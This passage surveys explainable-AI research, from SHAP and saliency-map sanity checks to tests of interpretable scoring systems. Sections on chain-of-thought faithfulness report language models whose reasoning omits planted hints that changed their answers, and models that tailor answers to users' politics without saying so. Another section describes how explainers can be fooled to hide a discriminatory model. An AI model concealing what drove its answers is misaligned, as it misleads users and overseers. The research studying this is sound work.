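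Most models can't run with an input missing, so "knows only the inputs in S" needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction over cases that share the known values. This average is hard to calculate, so a common shortcut fills in the missing values as if they were unrelated to the known ones. This can make the model predict for an impossible patient, such as an 85-year-old with a toddler's weight. Exact calculation is also slow, because each extra input doubles the number of sets. With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets, so SHAP software usually works from a sample.

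### Colouring in an image

Single pixels mean little to people, so methods for images usually produce heat maps, also called saliency maps. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the internal values of convolutional networks, which scan an image for small patterns and then for combinations of them. The last scanning layer holds many grids of numbers, often 14 by 14, and each grid shows where in the image some pattern occurs.

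To explain the label "dog", Grad-CAM first works out how much the dog score would rise if each number in a grid rose slightly. This rate of change is called a gradient. Averaging the gradients over a grid gives that grid a weight, which is large if its pattern counts strongly towards "dog". The method then adds the grids together:

heat map = positive part of (weight₁ × grid₁ + weight₂ × grid₂ + …)

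Grad-CAM drops negative values because they probably belong to other objects, then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is coarse, so it can show a dog but not which details of the dog mattered. To sharpen it, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to single pixels and discards the negative ones along the way. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

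Heat maps can expose a bad model, much as LIME did. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. In those pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM heat maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

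The evidence that the maps are faithful is weaker. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image, measured how much the network's score changed, and compared the results with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also altered a photo of a dog and a cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.9%. Grad-CAM's maps for "dog" and "cat" still located the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, but it also means that a sensible map for "dog" is no evidence that the network predicts a dog.

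### Showing a similar or an altered case

An explanation by similar cases shows the user past cases that the model treats as close to the new one, along with their actual outcomes. A neural network turns every case into a long list of numbers before it produces an output, and the software finds the training cases whose numbers are nearest to those of the new case. The user can compare real outcomes, as with the similar meals in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but has to work out what the cases have in common.

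A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The software searches for the closest case to the original that falls on the other side of a threshold. Suppose a hospital moves patients to intensive care if their predicted risk is above 50%. For an older patient with high lactate, one counterfactual is "with normal lactate, the predicted risk would have been 20%", and another is "for a younger patient, it would have been 30%". Both are true, and either change would reverse the decision, so the designer has to choose which to show. For a loan applicant, the useful counterfactual usually involves something the applicant can change.

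Counterfactuals have an advantage over scores, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered case and confirm the result. But it is easy to read too much into them. The sentence about lactate describes the model, and a doctor can't conclude from it that lowering the patient's lactate would save them. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2025) argues more generally that explainable AI methods can describe how a model works but are limited in showing why it works in terms of biological cause and effect, so they are a poor basis for advice to patients.

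Grad-CAM also has a counterfactual version. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients so that the map shows which regions lower the network's confidence in a label. In a photo of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should mark the dog, because the network would be more confident in that label if the dog were removed.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

A heat map can look convincing simply because it outlines the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heat map after each step. Randomizing the parameters erases what the network learned, so a method that explains the network should then give a very different map.

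Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even after every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the shape of the bird, but whether a pixel counted for or against the label was no longer related to the original map.

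Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what digits look like. If a heat map of a CT scan stayed the same after someone retrained the network on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

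Later work has made the results for particular methods less certain. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a single digit has only one thing to highlight, so a trained and an untrained network might both produce the same correct map. They designed tasks where the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each picture paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

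Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a completely uninformative map can score very well on the randomisation test, because the test rewards maps that change and random noise always changes. Randomising only the last layers also leaves the earlier ones intact. If those earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that had done better on the randomisation test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measure.

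None of these critics defends a method that really is independent of the model. The test can still detect such a method, but it isn't good enough to rank the others, and passing it is only weak evidence that a map is right.

### Methods that disagree

Someone who distrusts one explanation might run several and see whether they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had run into explanations that disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

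Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, news articles and photos. Among the 11 words that each method ranked highest in the news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On photos, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had a rank correlation of only 0.001 on single pixels. The methods tended to disagree more with more inputs and more complex models, which is where people most need an explanation.

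Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and engineers conflicting explanations and asked how they chose between them. In 86% of the answers, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the conflicts that included it.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the coma model, a gradient method gives age the same score for every patient, which is its weight in the formula, b. SHAP gives it b × (the patient's age − the average age), if the inputs are independent. A patient of average age therefore gets a SHAP score of zero for age, even though the model would make a different prediction if the patient were older. Both scores are faithful, but the gradient describes what would happen if the input changed, while SHAP describes what sets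 this patient apart from the average one. A user who doesn't know which of these a bar chart shows will probably misread it.

One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to change the model instead of the methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different methods agree more, with a setting for how much agreement to aim for. This spares users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

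Some disagreement is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two blood tests carry nearly the same information. A hospital that trains its model twice on the same patients may get one model that relies on the first test and another, equally accurate, that relies on the second. A faithful ranking would change from one model to the other, so it would not be stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it does not rank the two tests against each other, which makes it incomplete.

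### Fooling the explainer

The disagreements so far involve no deception, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest developer can hide what a model does. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, many of which look nothing like real ones. A lender could train a second model to tell the two apart, and apply a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to artificial cases. The explanation would then mostly reflect the harmless rule and show race playing little or no part. The paper demonstrated this on data from criminal justice and lending.

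More realistic artificial cases would make the trick harder, because the second model would have less information to use. They would also bring SHAP closer to its original definition, which averages over cases that could really occur. But this defence isn't available to an auditor who has only the lender's explanations and can't run the model on applicants they choose.

### Questions that the scores can't answer

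SHAP can also mislead when everyone is honest and the calculation is exact. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether users can predict from the scores how the model would behave if an input changed. They studied methods that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's part.

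A feature's score may not show how the prediction would change if the feature changed. Suppose a model predicts risk from blood pressure alone, the predicted risk is high when the pressure is either very low or very high, and the average prediction is 30%. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average, so blood pressure, as the only feature, gets the whole difference. A patient with very low pressure and a patient with very high pressure may both have a predicted risk of 50%, which gives both a score of +20 percentage points. But if their blood pressure rose, the prediction would fall for the first patient and rise for the second.

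In this example the user could guess which patient is which. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with a flexible enough model there is nothing to base a guess on. Pick any score for an input and any way the model might behave near the case, and there is a model with both. It follows that, for any rule a user might apply to the scores,

rate of correct alarms ≤ rate of false alarms

where an alarm might be "this X-ray model reacts to the hospital's watermark", and both rates are for the models on which the rule does worst. A coin toss does equally well. The theorem needs two assumptions, which neural networks normally meet. The model must be able to bend sharply outside the neighbourhood of the case, and the average must include cases from outside that neighbourhood.

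Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the scores can mislead outside this worst case, when a model is not designed to defeat SHAP. For a family of very simple curves, they show that the score has the wrong sign for the direction of the effect at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets and checked the scores against what the networks did when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding the inputs that mattered. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

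Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who used Shapley values to decide which entry requirements a clinical trial could drop. The researchers took a value near zero to mean that a requirement had no effect on patients' survival, but a requirement can affect survival and still have a value near zero.

The simple remedy they propose is to decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model many times with the input changed and look at the outputs. A doctor who wants to know what the model would predict for the patient above if lactate were normal can run it once with that change, which gives 20%, and doesn't need Shapley values. This method requires access to the model and a precise question, and it covers only the changes someone thought to try.

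In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite failures like these as a reason to abandon post hoc explanation for users. They argue that if an explanation matched a black box completely, the black box would simply be an interpretable model, so any explanation that is still needed must be either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. The premise is fair, and Ribeiro and colleagues said much the same when they introduced LIME, but a partial explanation can still be useful. The students learned what they needed to know about the wolf model from the snow explanation, even though it left out nearly everything else about the model.

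### When explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help people make better decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

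Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that people can pay little attention to explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final decision. Some got no explanation, and the others got feature scores as highlighting, a bar chart or text. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation that told participants to pick the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. They were not careless in general, since participants improved from 66% correct alone to 72% with the AI. But the AI had agreed with them in the case with the hidden instruction, and participants spent only about half as long on advice that matched their own prediction.

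When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Using the measures defined by Schemmer and colleagues, this gives a RAIR of 0.48 and an RSR of 0.66. With text, people with no experience of AI switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text was very persuasive but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience did better with text, switching in 51% and 37% of cases. The comparison between formats is shaky because the text and bar charts were tested in a later round with a different AI, and the analysis was exploratory.

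Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found the opposite of Bansal's result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain, and don't check if it isn't worth it. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze, and the AI suggested one. The explanation showed the AI's route, so people could spot a wrong suggestion by seeing where the route ran through a wall. This reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where following a line is much less work than solving the maze, but made little difference in easy ones, where people could find the exit themselves. Explanations that were harder to read helped less, and paying people for correct answers also affected how much they overrelied.

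*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses this idea to explain why so many experiments fail. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. The drawn route is close to a proof, but a doctor who sees a score of 30 points for lactate can agree that lactate matters and still not know whether this patient will die.

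Their argument also explains the methods' successes. The students already knew that snow is not part of a wolf, and anybody knows that a hairstyle doesn't make someone a nurse, so people could recognise the mistakes that the explanations exposed. A heat map over a chest X-ray can expose the same kind of mistake if it highlights a hospital's watermark. If it highlights a shadow on the lung, the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is cancer. Similar cases come somewhat closer to letting people check a prediction, because they include real outcomes. They did help people recognise the AI's errors in the meal experiment, though meals are much easier to compare than patients.

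## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write different explanations for a cardiologist and her patient, whereas a bar chart of feature scores is the same for both. The model can write in ordinary sentences and answer questions about the explanation afterwards. People often ask a model to explain its own answers. How much they can learn from the explanation depends partly on when the model wrote it.

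A language model produces text in short pieces and predicts each piece from all the text so far. Suppose a doctor asks one whether a patient has heart disease. If it writes "yes" and then its reasons, the reasons can't have caused the answer, because the model wrote the answer first. It predicted the reasons from the question and the "yes", and might have written equally fluent reasons for a "no". The reasons may still be accurate, since the patterns that led to the answer can also shape them, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

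A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer, but the model can also predict "yes" directly from the patient's data, whatever it has just written. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought influenced the answers of Claude, Anthropic's language model, by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the effect on the answers varied a great deal from task to task. If the model writes its reasoning as a program and a computer runs it, the answer follows from the text, but few open-ended questions can be turned into a program.

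Cited evidence, such as a passage from a medical study, reveals even less about how the model reached its answer, since the model may have misread or ignored the passage. But the doctor can read the passage and judge whether it supports the answer. In a dialogue, the doctor can also ask follow-up questions, such as which finding mattered most. The replies are again rationales written after the answer, so they are no more faithful to the original calculation, but the doctor chooses what they are about.

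### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot compare a chain of thought line by line with the calculation inside a large model, so they add something to the question that they know will affect the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added, for example, an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or sample questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These additions shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

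In the usual version, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they assume that the hint caused the switch. The result is

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

In a 2025 study, Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When the models used the hint, their chains of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail were not signs of a complete explanation.

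Young repeated the test with 498 questions and six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The five kinds of hint that added text produced 10,276 switches, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. The rate was 79.4% for hints that supposedly came from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model itself had given the same answer earlier.

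The higher average does not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the AI judge used a broader definition of a mention, and the model may have changed between the tests. Classifying the same 10,276 texts in a different way gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. When Young only moved the target option to the top of the list, without adding any text, the models switched to it 186 times. With the claim about an earlier answer, they switched 650 times. If 186 of those switches were accidents, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about half of the switches the hint caused, not 35.5%. *Investigating the interplay between contextual and parametric chain-of-thought faithfulness*, a paper in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language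 Models with Varied Explanations*, is part of an effort to find out how reliable such faithfulness measures are.

Most users read only the final answer, not the chain of thought. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought in Young's study but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero, so someone who reads only that model's answers would not learn that a hint had changed them.

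### Influences that arrive through tools

A model that uses software tools to carry out tasks as an agent reads emails, notes and search results as well as the user's messages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested what happens when such material reveals what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, the model is asked how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as either a plain summary or raw material such as an email chain.

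They used a stricter criterion than Young. The chain of thought had to contain a stated intention to adapt the answer to the preference, because a text can include one mention of someone's politics followed by an argument for the matching conclusion that appears to rest on the merits. On all 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, this intention appeared in the reasoning less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. The intention also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

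These rates cover only answers that follow the cue. To find how often a model adapts its answer without saying so, Gema and colleagues calculate

unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

Unstated adoption is the share of all cases in which a model's answer follows a cue but its reasoning does not mention this. If half of the answers follow the cue and the reasoning mentions this in 60% of those, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in messages. Instructing models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated adoption rose for cues in messages.

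Gema and colleagues also had another AI, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate how much each answer was tailored to the user. It would rate a random tailored answer higher than a random untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the question and answer improved this by at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the cues came from tools.

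Tests with planted cues can show that an explanation fails to mention the cue, but not whether the rest of the explanation is accurate. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that better models are harder to mislead with a hint, which leaves fewer changed answers to study. They prefer to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

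### Predicting the answer to a related question

If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses such inferences to adapt the counterfactual test of simulatability to written explanations. The altered input is a related question, and the researchers compare the answer a reader infers from the explanation with the answer the model gives. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim countries rarely eat pork, but when asked about pork belly, it said that was not hard to find there.

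GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions matched what readers inferred from its explanations 81.1% of the time when it wrote a chain of thought before answering and 83.9% when it wrote a rationale afterwards. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, though they had expected the chain of thought to do better because it can affect the answer. People's ratings of how convincing each explanation was had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the inferences (about 0.02). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations any more informative about the model.

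An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well readers would do with no explanation. Later researchers therefore ask for two predictions, one before the explanation and one after. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design and keeps the background text the same, so that only the question changes. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations improved the predictions of both people and AI judges. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more without help. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from their guessing more often. As in the earlier study, chains of thought were no better than rationales written afterwards.

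Mayne and colleagues adjust for the starting point:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%, meaning the explanation removes 30% of the errors. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. Other AI models made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with normalised gains of 11% to 36.5% and raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

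They then replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This is fairly good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model, beyond sensible reasons that anyone could supply.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, on the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the principle would have predicted that it would go straight again. A user who reads one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

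Mayne and colleagues checked whether models' explanations mislead mainly by hiding the use of sensitive features. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead if the two cases being compared differed in education, but no more likely if they differed in sex, race or age. This suggests that the models had more trouble describing complicated judgements than disclosing bias, at least in that task.

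### More words, more confidence

Users need to judge whether a model's answers are right, as well as predict them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how written explanations affect that judgement. Their 301 participants saw questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

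With the models' normal explanations, participants were much too confident on the multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers would have been higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out useful information that the models contained.

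In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations but kept the answers the same. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at recognising right answers. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

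The phrase "I am not sure" also lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it, whether or not the model had grounds for either. Asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it justified the doubt by writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

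The researchers picked out the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the true accuracy and they were better at spotting wrong answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to find a better one. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions. People with relevant expertise may be able to make better use of a warning that the AI is unsure, and trials have since tested language-model explanations on radiologists and primary care doctors.

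### Reading the evidence instead

People seldom check an AI's sources when doing so means leaving the page. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which only about 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links in an AI's answer. Its experiment put the evidence on the same screen. The 208 participants, recruited online, each assessed eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI labelled every claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, but half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents with a click, and had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

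One group saw the verdict and the percentage without a written explanation. Another read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, such as two passages that contradicted each other.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
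| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the explanation | 34% | 61% | 59% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, so neither kind of explanation clearly affected reliance. But far fewer participants opened all the documents when they had explanations. Some used the explanations as a summary, and others compared them with the evidence and noticed errors in the AI's logic. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, though both correlations were weak.

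*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* presents the method used for the uncertainty explanations as a way to make written explanations more faithful. The method finds the passages that most affect the model's certainty, then has the model write about how they agree or conflict. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every group had the evidence. Participants still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability instead. Evidence helps only if the reader can judge it, which also limits attempts to train models to write answers that people can check.

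### Fitting the explanation to the listener

In *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) argue that language models can finally adapt explanations to their audience. When an AI recommends a different dose, a nurse learns little from a SHAP score of +0.15 for kidney function. A language model could explain the medical reasoning in familiar words, in her own language, and answer her questions. Meske and colleagues base their proposal on theory, on observing and interviewing six nursing staff in German home care, and on interviewing six AI experts. This is useful evidence about what nurses want, but it doesn't show whether such explanations would improve their decisions.

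The proposal puts plausibility in context ahead of strict faithfulness to the algorithm. Its main question is "Why does this make sense?" rather than how the model arrived at the output. But a language model can also make a wrong dose seem sensible. If the system had reacted to a typing error in the patient's file, a feature score might reveal the error, while a plausible medical explanation would hide it. Meske and colleagues say that their approach can work alongside conventional explanations, which dosing decisions would also need.

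In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) use imagined users to illustrate both the need for conversation and its danger. Margaret, who is 72, asks a health app why it is worried about her. It replies with her average blood pressure and a medication adherence score of 61%. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her and she never mentions them to her doctor. A reply in smaller steps, with room for questions, might have helped. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it reminds him that he is travelling with a child and likes the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those facts affected the recommendation or the assistant only put them together afterwards to explain it.

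An experiment suggests that David's problem is real. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface for explanations with a dashboard. Users of the conversational interface understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly overrelied on the AI. The researchers think both interfaces may have led people to overestimate how deeply they understood the system.

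Conversation can therefore deal with unfamiliar vocabulary and too much detail, but it does not make the explanation true. It also makes it easier to rerun the model with an altered input, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. For example, the nurse could enter the same case with healthy kidneys and see what dose the model suggests. She should do this in a new conversation, because in the same one the model may just stay consistent with what it has already written.

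## Using models simple enough to follow

A nurse using an interpretable model to work out a dose could do the calculation herself and see what each fact about the patient contributed. If she used a language model, she could question it at length and still not know how it arrived at the dose. Developers mostly choose from four families of interpretable models: point scores, short decision trees, sums of curves, and networks that first predict named concepts and then use those to work out the answer.

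### Adding up points

A scoring system gives a few points for each fact that applies to a case, and the total corresponds to a risk. Physicians have developed hundreds of these systems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) traces them back to at least 1928, when a parole score included points for being a "ne'er do well". Experts have usually picked the items and points by hand, or fitted a weighted sum to data and then rounded the weights.

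Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers can ruin the resulting score. When Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, did this with data on who opens a bank account after a marketing call, every weight rounded to zero, so the score predicted the same 11.9% chance for everyone. People often try to avoid this by first multiplying the weights so that the largest becomes 5. But the points in these models add up to the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying them by five can turn a risk of 73% into 99%. On data about released prisoners, a five-item score made this way ranked people almost as well as the best score, but its predicted risks were off by 24 percentage points on average.

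Ustun and Rudin's own method, RiskSLIM, looks directly for the whole-number points that minimise

average of −log(probability the score gave to what actually happened) + C × number of items

The first part is small if the score gives a high probability to each patient's actual outcome, and C is the penalty for each extra item. Developers can add requirements, for example that the score has at most four items or that an earlier seizure never lowers the risk. There are too many combinations of points to try individually, so the program calculates the best result possible within a large group of combinations and discards the group if that can't beat the best result found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other score of the same form fits the training data better. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) proposes a variant that is designed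 to rank cases correctly and limits the number of questions a user has to answer.

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to help doctors decide which critically ill patients to monitor. Some of these patients have seizures with no visible signs, which doctors can detect only with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The score, 2HELPS2B, comes from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals. It has six items:

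- brief rhythmic discharges, which are short bursts of regular activity (2 points)
- lateralized periodic discharges, lateralized rhythmic delta activity or bilateral independent periodic discharges, three repeating patterns that arise on one side of the brain or on each side separately (1 point for any of them)
- an earlier seizure at any time in the patient's life (1 point)
- sporadic epileptiform discharges, which are isolated spikes typical of epilepsy (1 point)
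- any repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second (1 point)
- "plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern (1 point)

A patient with s points has a predicted risk of

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3−s))

where e is about 2.718. A patient with an earlier seizure and brief rhythmic discharges has three points, so the exponent is zero and the risk is 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%. Each further point multiplies the odds by e, so a fourth raises them from 1 to 2.7, which is a risk of 73%. The formula matches the risks that Struck and colleagues published:

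| Points | Formula | Published risk | Patients who had a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 5% | 3% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 88% | 84% |
| 6 | 95.3% | over 95% | 92% |

The score is most clearly wrong at two points, where it predicts a 27% risk of seizure but 34% of patients had one. With 650 recordings at that score, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Only ten recordings had six points, so the 92% figure is very rough. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction* describes a test on 2,111 other patients. Even when based on only the first hour of recording, the score was off by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

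### Trees, curves and concepts

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Older programs add one question at a time, always the one that helps most at that moment. According to Rudin, they may end up with 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer programs search for the whole tree with the lowest value of

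share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of end points

If λ, the penalty for each end point, is 0.01, an extra end point has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. A tree with four end points and a 20% error rate then has a total of 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. This is lower, and therefore better, than the total of 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25 for a tree with eight end points and a 17% error rate.

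A program called CORELS produces rule lists, which are decision trees with a single branch. Rudin describes a list it found in under a minute from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the same data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that takes in over 130 pieces of information.

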